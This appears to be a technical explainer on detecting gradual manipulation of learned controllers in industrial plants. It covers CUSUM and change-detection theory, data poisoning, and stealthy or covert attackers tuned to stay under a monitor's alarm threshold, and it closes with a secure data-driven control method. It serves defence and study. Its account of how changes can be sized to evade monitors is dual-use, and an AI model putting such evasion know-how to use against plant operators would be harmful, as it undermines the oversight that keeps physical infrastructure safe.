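# Detecting gradual manipulation of AI controllers in physical infrastructure

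## How a control loop works and how it can be altered slowly

Operational technology (OT) is the computers, sensors and actuators that run a physical process, such as a water plant, a power station or the ventilation of a large building. Engineers have traditionally written the rules that OT follows, but some plants now also use learned controllers, whose rules come from data or from trial and error. If a learned controller goes wrong suddenly, the people on shift will probably notice. But it can also go wrong in small steps over weeks or months, because somebody has tampered with the data it learns from, a sensor reports false values, or the plant itself has aged. The central question is whether statistical monitoring can raise an alarm before such a slow change does harm.

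Whether an alarm comes early enough depends on the detection delay, which is the time from the start of the change to the alarm, and the time to harm, which is the time from the start of the change to damage, injury or loss of service. An alarm a few seconds before the damage is of little use, because someone still has to find the cause and perhaps switch the plant to a fallback (a simpler, trusted mode of control).

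### The loop, in one water tank

NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the standard control loop in its 2023 guide to operational technology (OT) security. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the value to a controller. The controller compares the value with a set point, the target that engineers have chosen, and works out a command. An actuator, such as a valve or a motor, carries out the command, which changes the process. The sensor then measures the result, and the loop repeats.

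In a water tank's control loop, a gauge measures the level, and a small computer, the controller, opens or closes the inlet valve and starts or stops the outlet pump. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues worked with such a tank in a room-sized treatment plant in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016). Its low mark was 0.5 m and its high mark 0.8 m, and it overflowed at 1.1 m. When the gauge reading reaches the high mark, the controller closes the inlet valve. This is a closed loop, because the result of each command feeds back into the next one. NIST distinguishes it from an open loop, which follows established settings, and from manual mode, in which people control everything.

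The controller acts on the gauge reading, which may differ from the actual water level in the tank. If the gauge reads 10 cm low, the water will be 10 cm too high before the inlet closes, and the rule does not correct for this. The tank's rim is 30 cm above its high mark. If the gauge reading drifted lower by 1 cm a day, the water would reach the rim after 30 days.

Over any interval, the level in the tank must rise by the volume that flowed in minus the volume that flowed out, all divided by the area of the tank's base. Anyone who knows the flows can therefore predict the level and check the reading against it.

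### What changes when the controller is learned

A hand-written rule for the tank fits on one line, but industrial controllers are often more elaborate. The most common kind, the PID controller, bases its correction on the current error, the error accumulated over time and how fast the error is changing. Model predictive control chooses commands by using an explicit model to predict how the process will behave. In both cases, an engineer can still read the rule and explain why it is there.

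In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score for each outcome, and adjusts its rule for choosing actions to score better. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage version in which the program practises at length on an approximate model of a process, then keeps learning during operation to make up for the model's errors.

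Trial and error on a live plant is expensive and sometimes dangerous, so another branch of the field uses only stored records. *HOFLON* (2025) introduced such a method for starting up a process, and Chan, Evripidou and colleagues (2026) tested a refinement of it on a simulated polymerisation reactor in *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection*. They had records of 100 start-ups, fitted a statistical model to 95 of them and used the other five to check its predictions. Every half hour, the controller chose the action with the best predicted outcome. However, the model may predict a good outcome for an action only because the records contain no examples of anyone trying it. In the tests, 13 of 15 start-ups failed when the controller relied on the prediction alone, and none of the 15 failed when it subtracted a large enough penalty for uncertainty.

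A control rule stored in a neural network is hard to inspect. *Real-time optimization with online learning for pressure swing adsorption* (Rebello, Fontana and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that chooses the operating point of a simulated plant for separating methane from carbon dioxide. Based on the reported layer sizes, the network has about 600,000 adjustable numbers, too many for an engineer to read through and notice that a few have changed.

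The rule may also change routinely. A hand-written controller changes only when somebody edits it, but industrial models fitted to data are commonly retrained. *Slack More, Predict Better* (2026) describes the two usual modes of retraining: periodic, for example daily or weekly where the process drifts slowly, and triggered, for example after a sustained rise in prediction errors. For reinforcement learning, *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) outlines a continuing cycle of learning during operation, relearning from the logs between deployments, and redeployment. A change in the rule is therefore not evidence of a problem by itself.

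### Three things a monitor can watch

Monitoring can cover the physical process, the controller's outputs, or the controller's training data. These three kinds of monitoring fail in different circumstances, so it helps to consider them separately.

A monitor compares sensor readings with the predictions of a model of the plant. The difference is called the residual. If the model predicts a tank level of 0.62 m from the flows and the gauge reads 0.60 m, the residual is 2 cm. Engineers may derive the model from physical law, as they do for the tank, or fit it to past observations.

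A monitor watches the outputs by checking the controller's commands. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) recommends that operators log the inputs and outputs of AI components and set bounds for safe behaviour. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with eight other agencies from seven countries.

Monitoring training data mostly involves record-keeping. *AI Data Security* (2025), a joint paper by the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies, recommends keeping a signed record of where the data came from and who changed them. It also recommends using cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from a file that stop matching if anyone alters the file, and searching for anomalous entries before training.

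### Four slow routes to bad control

The earliest way to alter a controller is to change the stored records before engineers build the controller from them. Deliberate corruption of training data is called poisoning. According to NSA, it works because models learn their decision logic from data, so whoever can manipulate the data can manipulate the logic. Such a controller is wrong from its first day, but the consequences may build slowly, for instance as extra wear on a pump. A hash of the records will expose the tampering if somebody computed it beforehand, but it will not help if the records were false when the plant first stored them. *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson, 2026) proves that if part of a dataset was in unprotected storage, no test on the dataset alone can certify it as clean. Once the controller is running, the residuals may look normal,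 because the tank obeys physics whether or not the commands are sensible. The fault would have to show in the commands or in where the water level ends up.

Corrupted retraining data give an attacker the same opportunity again at every update, and each update can shift the rule a little. A monitor has somewhat more evidence in this case because it can compare the new batch of data with earlier batches and the updated controller with its predecessor. NSA wants the data cleaned before every training run and the run aborted if the database fails its certificate check.

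A routine check of an updated model can miss an error that matters in operation, even when nobody has tampered with the model. Rebello and colleagues retrained their network twice for a plant whose adsorbent, the material that captures the carbon dioxide, was wearing out. They trained one version on samples from the whole range of wear still to come, and the other only on samples from the fully worn state. On the samples held back for checking, the two versions had nearly the same average error in methane purity, 0.57 and 0.51 percentage points. In operation, the version trained at full wear kept purity above 92.4% once the plant had settled at its new operating point, but the version trained on the whole range let it fall below the 90% limit for the last 44 cycles. The held-back samples had the same mixture of conditions as the training samples, so they could not show the error at the end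 of the adsorbent's life. A poisoned batch could pass in the same way if its check samples came from the same source.

When live readings are false, the controller's rule is sound but its inputs are wrong, either because a sensor is faulty or because somebody alters the values on their way to the controller. The commands then look normal for the readings received. For example, a controller that receives a low level reading should open the inlet. The evidence is in the physical process, such as a level reading that disagrees with the flows or with a second gauge. CISA suggests training staff to check AI outputs against alternative sensors, including the human senses. None of this helps when the false readings agree with one another and with the monitor's model. A manipulation small enough, or consistent enough with normal behaviour, to raise no alarm in a given monitor is called a stealthy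 attack. Plants also store their readings, so a controller that later retrains on them will include the false ones in its training data.

A control loop can drift without anyone tampering with it, because catalysts lose activity, heat exchangers foul, and sensors go out of calibration. CISA describes another form of drift, specific to learned models, in which the plant changes its production process and the model has to operate in conditions that its training data never covered. Drift would appear in monitoring as residuals that grow slowly, or as inputs whose statistics move away from those of the training data.

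Manipulation can leave the same signs as drift. NSA offers a rule of thumb for telling them apart, which is that slow, gradual change is more likely to be drift and abrupt, dramatic change is more likely to be an attack. That seems reasonable for attackers who act quickly, but an operator who followed it would mistake a patient attacker's changes for drift. The mistake would be serious because the usual remedy for drift is to retrain on recent data, and if those data are false, retraining builds the manipulation into the controller.

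### From a residual to an alarm

Residuals are never exactly zero, because gauges are noisy and models are approximate. A monitor therefore needs a threshold and a rule for what to compare with it.

A stateless test checks each residual by itself. It raises an alarm if the level jumps 20 cm in a second, but it misses the gauge that drifts by a centimetre a day if the model predicts each second's level from the reading one second earlier. The drift adds about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre to each residual, far below the noise, however long the drift continues. A stateful test accumulates the residuals, for example as a moving average or a running total, so that small, persistent deviations add up. The standard version is the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM. Urbina and colleagues reviewed several dozen earlier detection schemes and found that the vast majority used stateless tests.

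Ordinary errors in the flow readings would add up along with any drift, so a CUSUM test subtracts a fixed allowance at every step to keep the total near zero in normal running. This also prevents a drift that stays within the allowance from accumulating.

Both kinds of test raise false alarms, and lowering the threshold shortens the detection delay but produces more of them. Urbina and colleagues argue for measuring the mean time between false alarms, since a percentage can make frequent alarms seem rare. A test that runs once a second with a false alarm rate of 0.1% will interrupt the operators about every 17 minutes. They would soon stop looking, and CISA lists alarm errors as a hazard in their own right because they distract people and lead to further mistakes.

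### When the alarm comes first

Rebello and colleagues' simulation shows both lengths of time. They triggered retraining with a stateful test, which added up each cycle's shortfall in methane purity as a fraction of a reference value. Twenty cycles at 1% below the reference would trigger retraining, as would forty cycles at 0.5% below. The only harm in this case was a loss of service, in the form of gas below the 90% purity limit.

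In one run the adsorbent aged steadily. The trigger fired after 47 cycles, when purity had fallen from 92.7% to 91.8%. Without correction, purity would have crossed the limit about 65 cycles later, which is some 14 hours at roughly 13 minutes per cycle. The simulated ageing was fast, with half the capacity gone in about a day and a half, so a real plant would presumably have longer. The decline also steepened. Purity fell by 0.9 points over the first 15% of capacity lost and by 6.4 points over the last 15%, so an operator who extrapolated from the early trend would have overestimated the time left.

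In another run, the carbon dioxide in the feed rose abruptly from 40% to 50%. Purity fell below the 90% limit after two cycles, but the trigger fired only after 21, with purity at 77%. Much of that delay was a design choice, because the test ignored the first 15 cycles after the change and then required the deviation to persist for five. A stateless alarm set at the limit would have fired at the second cycle, still too late to prevent the breach. With cases like this in mind, CISA urges caution with AI that acts directly on control, since problems "can escalate before operators become aware of them".

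A slow change can therefore be easier to catch in time than a fast one, but the 14 hours depended on an accurate purity reading. If the purity sensor's reading had drifted upward as the adsorbent wore out, the running total could have stayed near zero while the gas's actual purity fell below the limit.

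## Theory: how fast a change can be detected

A monitor cannot detect a change the instant it happens, because the first noisy readings after the change look much like the ones before it. Evidence has to build up, and the theory of quickest change detection gives a lower limit on the detection delay for any chosen mean time between false alarms.

In the basic problem, readings arrive one at a time. Until some unknown moment they come from one probability distribution, which describes normal operation, and afterwards they come from another. After each reading, the monitor either raises the alarm or waits for the next. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025) traces the field to the quality-control charts that Shewhart published in 1931. The simplest Shewhart chart is a stateless test that raises an alarm when a single reading lands more than three standard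 deviations from the mean for normal operation. The standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely noisy readings scatter.

### Page's running total

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed the CUSUM test. It gives each reading a score, Z. To find the score, divide the probability of the reading under the changed distribution by its probability under the normal one, and take the logarithm. A reading that fits the changed distribution better scores above zero, and one that fits normal operation better scores below zero. The running total W then follows a simple rule:

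Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + Zₙ)

Here n is the number of the latest reading, Zₙ is its score and Wₙ₋₁ is the total before it arrived. The total starts at zero, and the alarm sounds when it reaches a threshold. Whenever the total would fall below zero, the rule resets it to zero. Without the reset, a month of normal readings would push the total far below zero, and it would take a long time to reach the threshold after a real change. The rule gives the same result as trying every possible starting time for the change and keeping the one that best explains the readings, but it needs only one addition and one comparison per reading.

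For Gaussian noise (the bell curve), suppose each reading is measured in standard deviations from the normal mean, and the change raises the mean by δ of these units. The score is then δ × (reading − δ/2). Engineers divide this by δ, so the test adds each reading and subtracts an allowance k equal to half the shift. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, notes that a small k suits small shifts but makes the test slow to react to large ones. A common default is k = 0.5, which is designed for a shift of one standard deviation. A second total, with the signs reversed, covers downward shifts.

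An online textbook chapter, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, works through 15 simulated readings with a normal mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. From the eighth reading on, the true mean is about 1.3 standard deviations higher. No reading leaves the limits of 35 and 65, so the single-reading test never raises an alarm. The CUSUM, with k = 0.5 and a threshold of 5, is 0.14 after the seventh reading. It then rises to 1.59, 2.99, 4.35, 4.98 and 5.91, raising an alarm at the fifth reading after the change. The CUSUM is less reliable for dating the change. It had been above zero since the second reading, so an engineer who took that reading as the start of the change would be six readings too early.

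### What judging each reading alone costs

The same chapter gives the average number of readings before an alarm, called the average run length. With no shift, this is the average number of readings between false alarms. The last column below is for the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), which gives older readings less weight. Here the newest reading has a weight of 20%.

| Shift in the mean (standard deviations) | Single-reading test | CUSUM | EWMA |
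|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

With one reading an hour, the single-reading test would take almost two days on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation. The CUSUM would take about ten hours and raise fewer false alarms. For a shift of three standard deviations, the single-reading test is slightly faster because one reading is often enough. Engineers therefore often run both tests.

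A CUSUM detects a change most slowly when its total is at zero as the change begins. Engineers who have just restarted a process and want a quicker check can start the total at half the threshold instead. The average delay for a shift of one standard deviation then drops from 10.4 readings to 6.35, while the mean time between false alarms falls only from 465 readings to 430.

### The limit on delay

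Page measured the delay for a change that was already present at the first reading. Real changes happen at unknown times, and Tartakovsky and colleagues explain that no test has the shortest delay no matter when the change happens. Which test is best therefore depends on how one treats the time of the change.

Shiryaev (1963) treated the time of the change as random, with the same chance of a change at every step. The solution, summarised in Karunamuni and Zhang's *Empirical Bayes Detection of a Change in Distribution*, is to raise the alarm as soon as the probability that the change has already happened, given the readings so far, exceeds a fixed level. Maintenance records might supply the daily chance of a change for a part that wears out, but there is no obvious way to estimate it for sabotage.

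Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, assumed no probability distribution for the time of the change. He judged a test by its longest average delay over all possible change times and all possible readings before the change. In 1985 Pollak proposed a less strict criterion, which also takes the worst change time but averages over the earlier readings. He paired it with the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which is similar to CUSUM but adds up the evidence for all possible change times instead of keeping only the strongest. With a suitably randomised starting value, the procedure's delay approaches the best possible as false alarms become rarer.

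Moustakides (2008), in *Sequential Change Detection Revisited*, argues that Lorden's criterion, which can look too pessimistic, describes a different situation from Shiryaev's and Pollak's. It allows the time of the change to be linked to the readings, while theirs assume the two are unrelated. In a plant, they will often be linked. A valve may stick because of a pressure surge that the gauges recorded, and a saboteur who can see the readings can use them to choose when to act.

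Lorden proved that when false alarms are rare, the smallest achievable worst-case delay is approximately

delay ≈ log γ / I

where γ is the required mean time between false alarms, counted in readings, and log is the natural logarithm. The quantity I is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different the changed distribution is from the normal one. It equals the average score of a reading after the change, as *High-Dimensional Sequential Change Detection* (2025) also sets out, so it is the amount of evidence that each new reading adds on average. If the two distributions are identical it is zero, and no test can tell them apart. The formula then has a simple interpretation. A threshold of log γ is high enough to keep false alarms as rare as required, and after the change the total climbs towards it by about I per reading.

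Lorden also proved that CUSUM attains this limit to first order, meaning that the ratio between its delay and the smallest possible delay approaches one as γ grows. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion, so no test with the same false alarm rate has a shorter delay. Both proofs assume that the readings are independent, that the engineer knows both distributions exactly, and that the change is abrupt and permanent.

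For a shift of δ standard deviations in Gaussian noise, I equals δ²/2, so the delay is about 2 log γ / δ², and halving the shift quadruples it. The run lengths above agree only roughly, since γ is just 465 there. For a shift of one standard deviation, the formula gives 12.3 readings, compared with 10.4 in the table. For half a standard deviation, it gives 49, compared with 38. In the table, halving the shift multiplies the delay by 3.7 rather than 4. This ratio would be lower still if the engineer reset k for the smaller shift, because according to Bourazas, k = δ/2 gives the shortest delay.

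Small shifts take much longer to detect than large ones. Suppose a monitor takes a reading every second and may raise one false alarm a year, so that γ is about 32 million and its logarithm is 17.3. By the formula, the best possible delay is 35 seconds for a shift of one standard deviation, 58 minutes for a tenth of that, and four days for a hundredth. Reducing false alarms adds much less delay. The test described earlier that interrupts operators every 17 minutes has a γ of 1,000, with a logarithm of 6.9. Cutting its false alarms to one a year makes them more than 30,000 times rarer but lengthens the best possible delay only two and a half times. Noise affects the delay as much as the size of the shift does. Halving a sensor's scatter doubles δ, which cuts the delay to a quarter.

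### When the size of the change is unknown

To choose k, an engineer has to know the size of the shift, which is rarely possible. Generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) tests deal with this by trying every possible size and starting time and using the combination that best fits the readings. *Sequential Change Detection for Learning in Piecewise Stationary Bandit Environments* (2025) analyses GLR and Shiryaev–Roberts tests for a case where the designer knows the distribution of readings before the change, but knows only a limit on how widely they scatter afterwards.

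Page's one-line update generally no longer works, so the test has to go back over stored readings, which takes more computation every day. A windowed test limits this computation by considering only recent starting times for the shift. T. L. Lai proved in 1998 that such a test can still match the theoretical limit to first order, even when the shift's size is unknown, by averaging over the possible sizes. His result requires the window to be at least about as long as the limiting delay. In the example above, a test for a shift of a hundredth of a standard deviation would need to keep about four days of readings. With only an hour of readings, it would lack most of the evidence it needs.

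The EWMA is a simpler compromise, since it gives older readings gradually less weight and needs no search. The choice of weight still favours some sizes of shift over others. Raising the weight on the newest reading from 20% to 40% cuts the time to detect a shift of three standard deviations from 2.36 readings to 1.95, but increases it from 40 readings to 58 for a shift of half a standard deviation. An international standard, *Control charts*, describes EWMA charts as especially worthwhile where detecting a small or moderate shift is vital and where safety is at risk.

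### When the change grows gradually

Drift and patient manipulation build up gradually. Yakir, Krieger and Pollak analysed changes whose size varies with time. In Gaussian noise, the information accumulated after n readings is half the sum of the squared deviations. For a constant shift, this sum grows in proportion to n. For a steady ramp, it grows roughly as the cube of n, so most of the information comes from the later readings.

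The general theory of such changes is fairly new. *FAST* (2026) credits Liang and colleagues with a lower limit on the detection delay when the distribution keeps shifting after the change. A windowed CUSUM attains this limit if the designer knows the course of the change, and a GLR version does so if only some parameters of that course are unknown. Tartakovsky and colleagues give a corresponding rule for deciding between two fixed hypotheses. The expected number of readings in that case is the number needed for the accumulated information to reach the logarithm of the inverse of the tolerated error rate.

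The same rule gives a rough estimate of the delay in detecting a ramp. In the water tank example, where the gauge drifts by 1 cm a day, a second, sound gauge could be added for comparison and both read every second. The noise in the difference between them is assumed to have a standard deviation of 1 cm. If that noise is independent from second to second and one false alarm a year is acceptable, the information reaches the required level after about two and a half hours. By then the faulty gauge is wrong by about a millimetre, and the tank is still almost 30 days from overflowing. A CUSUM with the default allowance of half a standard deviation would take longer.

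If the gauge drifted half as fast, the delay would rise to about four hours, but the error at the alarm would be only 0.8 mm. In this idealised setting, a slower drift takes longer to detect but causes a smaller error by the time the alarm sounds. This helps the defender when harm begins at a fixed error, as it does when a tank overflows. The advantage disappears once the gauge drifts more slowly than the monitor's reference normally does.

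### Detecting a change before a deadline

The average delay is a poor guide to harm, because a test with a short average delay can still raise many alarms too late. If a tank overflows an hour after a valve fails, an alarm at 61 minutes is hardly better than one at 90. The single-reading test in the table takes 44 readings on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation. Since each reading has the same chance of triggering it, more than a third of such shifts would still be undetected after 44 readings, and a tenth after 100.

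One remedy is to start from the delay that the plant can tolerate. In *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution*, Mei (2006) reverses the usual problem by fixing the required detection delay and minimising the frequency of false alarms. However, this delay is still an average.

Transient change detection replaces the average delay with a deadline. *Sensitivity Analysis of the Sequential Test for Detecting Cyber-Physical Attacks* (Do, Fillatre and Nikiforov) applies it to attacks that last for a limited number of readings, L, and counts any later alarm as a miss. The test is designed to minimise the probability of a miss for the worst possible starting time. It must also keep the probability of a false alarm within any period of a given length below a cap, which replaces the usual constraint on the mean time between false alarms.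 An operator can use such a cap directly, for example as the chance of a false alarm during one shift. The paper mainly considers short attacks, but it also cites safety-critical applications, where the delay must stay below a set value. If L is the time to harm minus the time operators need to respond, the probability of a miss is the probability that the alarm comes too late.

This criterion leads to a finite moving average test, which multiplies each of the last L residuals by a weight that reflects the expected course of the attack, adds them up and compares the sum with a threshold. For a constant shift, the weights are equal. Over L readings, a shift of δ standard deviations adds δ × L to the sum, while the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of √L. If the shift is half a standard deviation and the threshold is three times the noise in the sum, a deadline of 16 readings gives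 a shift of 8 against a threshold of 12, and a test applied once, at the deadline, would miss the change 84% of the time. With 100 readings, the shift adds 50, the threshold is 30, and the test would miss about 2% of the time. If the deadline is too short, lowering the threshold enough to detect the change reliably would cause many more false alarms. The plant would instead need a less noisy sensor, more frequent readings or a larger safety margin.

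Do and colleagues tested the moving average on a simulated water network with two treatment plants, two reservoirs, a tank and four pressure sensors. In the simulated attack, one reservoir lost water, a pump stopped and two of the sensors gave false values. At the same false-alarm probability, the moving average missed fewer attacks than a stateless test, an ordinary CUSUM or a windowed CUSUM with a constant threshold. This result is consistent with Moustakides's proof, which shows that CUSUM is optimal for a different criterion, worst-case average delay.

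The advantage depends on choosing the settings well. The authors designed the test for an attack of eight readings with a known course. When the simulated attack was shorter or weaker than that, the probability of a miss rose considerably. When it was longer, the probability stayed the same, because an alarm after the eighth reading counted as a miss anyway. Operators would discover such a mismatch only when an attack came, because the false alarm rate in normal running does not depend on how long or how strong a real attack would be.

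### How the assumptions fare in a plant

Readings from a real process are rarely independent. If a tank is slightly fuller than expected now, it will still be slightly fuller a second later. Engineers usually deal with this by testing residuals from a Kalman filter, a standard method that estimates the plant's state and corrects the estimate with each new reading. If the model and the assumed noise levels are right, the residuals are independent and the classical theory applies. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) shows how to set a CUSUM threshold for such residuals that gives a chosen false alarm rate. If the assumed noise levels are wrong, the residuals become correlated again. In the simulated water network, false alarms and misses both increased as the true noise rose.

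Lai's 1998 results show that CUSUM remains optimal to first order for dependent readings if the average score per reading after the change settles to a constant and some technical conditions hold. But the scores must be computed from the correct distribution of each reading given all the earlier ones, which is hard to know for a working plant.

Correlation can also make fast sampling look more useful than it is. In the example with two gauges, suppose the errors change so slowly that only one reading every ten minutes adds new information. The detection delay then grows from two and a half hours to about 18 hours. That would still be early enough for a tank with a margin of 30 days, but not for a process with a margin of a few hours. A designer who treated the readings as independent would also set the threshold too low and get far more false alarms than planned.

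Plants also change their normal behaviour, for instance when demand rises or production switches to another product. For a power grid, Zhang and Wang (2018), in *Quickest Detection of Time-Varying False Data Injection Attacks*, point out that the control centre cannot tell from the statistics of the meter readings alone whether a change comes from load or from false data. Their test therefore uses only the part of the readings that no state of the grid could produce, so it cannot detect false data that fit the grid's equations. The computing time for the most direct extension of CUSUM grows exponentially with the number of observations. They replace it with a version whose computing time grows only linearly, and prove how high its threshold must be for a required mean time between false alarms.

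Retraining a learned controller can also change how the plant normally runs. Engineers could let the monitor relearn its baseline after each retraining, but a baseline that follows the plant closely will also follow a slow manipulation. Most of the theory also assumes, as *FAST* notes, that the monitor receives every reading, but a plant may sample some of its sensors only occasionally.

Feedback also makes changes harder to detect, because a good controller removes much of the evidence. If a tank springs a small leak, the controller lets in more water and the level stays about where it should be. If the controller cancels nine-tenths of a shift in the level, the remaining tenth carries a hundredth of the information, so a test on the level alone takes about a hundred times as long. The leak would show much sooner in the controller's commands, because they keep the inlet valve open for longer.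 With the low-reading gauge described earlier, the controller holds the false reading at its target.

The Kalman filter can hide a fault in a similar way, since it corrects its estimate towards the sensor readings. A tank's level stays constant unless water flows in or out, so nothing in the model pulls the estimate back. If a gauge develops a constant error, the residuals jump at first and then shrink as the estimate takes on the same error. A permanent fault therefore affects the residuals only briefly, and if the test misses it then, collecting more residuals will not help. Comparing the gauge with a second, independent one avoids both problems, because neither the controller nor the filter can remove the difference between the two readings.

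## Theory: what monitoring data alone cannot reveal

The proof that CUSUM is optimal applies to a change that is fixed in advance and does not depend on the monitor's settings. Accidental faults usually meet these conditions, but a saboteur who knows the settings can tailor the change to them. Someone who can alter enough of the data may leave no evidence in it.

### When the change depends on the test

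Lorden's formula for the shortest possible detection delay is log γ / I, where γ is the required mean time between false alarms and I is the average evidence in each reading. The formula treats I as fixed, but Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026) let I depend on γ in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*. Their opponent knows γ and keeps the change closer to normal operation when γ is larger. They call the opponent covert if the detection delay then grows in proportion to γ.

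Making false alarms ten times rarer adds a constant amount to the detection delay when the change is fixed, but makes the delay about ten times longer against a covert opponent.

Lorden's formula also becomes inaccurate for very small changes. Exact formulas exist for continuous monitoring, and *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2025) studies the same kind of opponent in that setting. Ramtin and colleagues proved that the corresponding formulas for separate readings become accurate as the change shrinks. The table below compares the exact formulas with Lorden's for one reading a second and one false alarm a year.

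| Shift in the mean (standard deviations) | Delay by Lorden's formula | Delay by the exact formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 58 minutes | 37 minutes |
| 0.01 | 4 days | 35 hours |
| 0.001 | 400 days | 47 days |
| 0.0001 | 109 years | 259 days |

Lorden's formula cannot be right in the last two rows, because a false alarm would come sooner on average than the delay the formula gives. In the last row, the monitor raises an alarm after 259 days on average, compared with 365 days when nothing is wrong, so an operator would learn very little from an alarm.

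For a gauge with 1 cm of noise, a shift that small is a thousandth of a millimetre. It will not make a tank overflow, but it may still matter where harm accumulates, such as wear on a pump or lost product. Ramtin and colleagues therefore measure total damage as the detection delay multiplied by a quantity that increases with the size of the change. Where harm begins only when the error reaches a fixed size, the defender mainly needs to know how large an error can persist without triggering an alarm.

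### Stealth against a particular monitor

A manipulation that one monitor misses may set off another, so researchers define stealth relative to a particular test and threshold. Murguia and Ruths use a strict definition, under which the monitor never raises an alarm. *Ensuring Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (Griffioen, Krogh and Sinopoli, 2022) requires only that the probability of an alarm stay below a chosen level at every step. The looser definition is probably more realistic, since every monitor raises some false alarms and operators may not notice a few more.

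Given this definition, a defender can calculate the most harm an undetected attacker could do. The threshold limits how large the residuals can be without triggering an alarm. The defender can then use a model of the plant to calculate how far sustained residuals of that size can push the monitor's estimate of the plant's state from the truth. If the plant settles by itself, the effect of old errors fades and the total deviation has an upper limit. Murguia and Ruths calculated this limit for the worst case, an attacker who knows the whole system and can alter every sensor reading.

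They found that the long-run limit is proportional to the square root of the threshold for a stateless test, and to the square root of the allowance for a CUSUM. The CUSUM's own threshold affects only the early part of the attack. This suggests tuning the monitor by making the allowance as small as possible, then setting the threshold for an acceptable false alarm rate. Their CUSUM adds up squared residuals, scaled so that each sensor contributes 1 per step on average in normal running. The allowance must therefore be larger than the number of sensors.

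They tested this on a simulated chemical reactor with three sensors and a false alarm rate of 2%. With an allowance of 6, the limit for the stateless test was 1.28 times the limit for the CUSUM. By their formula, reducing the allowance to 3.15, just above the minimum, would lower the CUSUM's limit by another 28%. But the threshold would have to rise from 4.1 to 12.3, so the monitor would be slower to react to a large, sudden fault.

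A false alarm rate of 2% is too high for most plants, since at one reading a second it produces a false alarm every 50 seconds on average. The CUSUM's advantage should be greater at the lower rates that plants need, because making false alarms rarer raises the stateless test's threshold, and with it the limit on undetected deviation, while the CUSUM's allowance can stay the same.

This limit exists only for plants that settle without control. If a plant is unstable without control, an undetected error can grow indefinitely. The water tank is a borderline case where small errors can keep adding up, and the theorem gives no limit.

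Griffioen and colleagues studied a monitor that adds up squared residuals over a sliding window. For a given threshold, a longer window limits undetected errors more tightly. But it also collects more noise, so the operator has to raise the threshold to keep the false alarm rate the same, which cancels part of the gain.

Tuning cannot help against an attacker who knows the plant's model and can alter every command and every reading. As Griffioen and colleagues explain, such an attacker can keep the readings' statistics exactly as they are in normal operation, so no test on the readings can detect the attack.

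For this case, they calculate how long the plant can remain safe under an undetected attack. They define a region that contains the plant's state with a chosen probability. During an attack, the region can grow by at most a certain factor per step, partly because actuators have physical limits. Under normal control, it shrinks. For example, if the region grows by at most 1% a second and the plant stays safe until the region has quadrupled, the plant can withstand about 139 seconds of undetected attack. If the region then shrinks by 0.5% a second under normal control, recovery takes about 277 seconds.

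An operator can use such a figure without waiting for an alarm, for instance by reloading a trusted copy of the control software at regular intervals. The interval must be shorter than the time the plant can withstand an attack, and the detection delay then no longer matters. The method still needs a component that the attacker cannot reach, such as the mechanism that reloads the software. If the attacker may have corrupted the control software itself, the monitor must also run somewhere protected.

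### Why no test can certify unprotected records

A learned controller depends on stored records as well as live readings. Shinohara and colleagues asked what a test can establish from the records alone. In their setting, the operator has no model of the plant but knows which storage locations are protected. The protected locations hold the commands and some sensors' records, and an attacker may have changed the other records in any way.

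They prove that no test on such a dataset can certify it as clean, because two different plants can leave identical records. One plant's records are genuine. The other plant's records were different until someone altered them, and they now match the first plant's. A test that uses only the records must give the same result for both. Any test that passes a clean dataset will therefore also pass some poisoned dataset, although clumsy tampering may still be easy to spot.

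Adding sensors does not remove the problem, and neither does knowing how many sensors' records the attacker changed. Engineers often rely on redundant sensors to expose a false one, but this requires knowing the plant's measurement structure, meaning how each sensor's reading depends on the plant's state. Suppose a tank has two gauges, and the second gauge's records are always half the first's. An engineer who knows that both gauges report the level in centimetres can tell that something is wrong, but someone who has only the records cannot, because the second gauge might use a different scale. If engineers know the measurement structure and have enough overlapping sensors, they can also work out which records are false. Without knowing the structure, they need another assumption, such as that a long enough stretch of the records is unaltered.

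Shinohara and colleagues also proved that unprotected records cannot improve any worst-case guarantee. Tampering could explain any value in these records, so they cannot rule out any plant that is consistent with the protected records. For the same reason, the dataset cannot guarantee that a quantity stays within its safety limit if the records of that quantity are unprotected. Shinohara and colleagues recommend protecting the records of every sensor that measures a quantity with a hard safety limit. For the water tank, the level records would come first.

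### Recovering with live measurements

The authors' remedy builds on data-enabled predictive control (DeePC), which predicts the plant's behaviour directly from stored records instead of fitting a model first. If the records are clean, free of noise and varied enough, DeePC performs as well as model predictive control with an exact model. Their version, Secure DeePC, works as follows:

1. The controller starts with the protected records only. It adds a small random signal to its commands so that the live data will cover enough different behaviour.
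2. Once the live data are varied enough, it uses them to learn how the readings of the unprotected sensors depend on recent commands and on the protected sensors.
3. It applies this relationship to the old protected records and calculates what the unprotected records should have contained. Any difference from the stored values reveals tampering.
4. It then runs ordinary DeePC on the repaired dataset.

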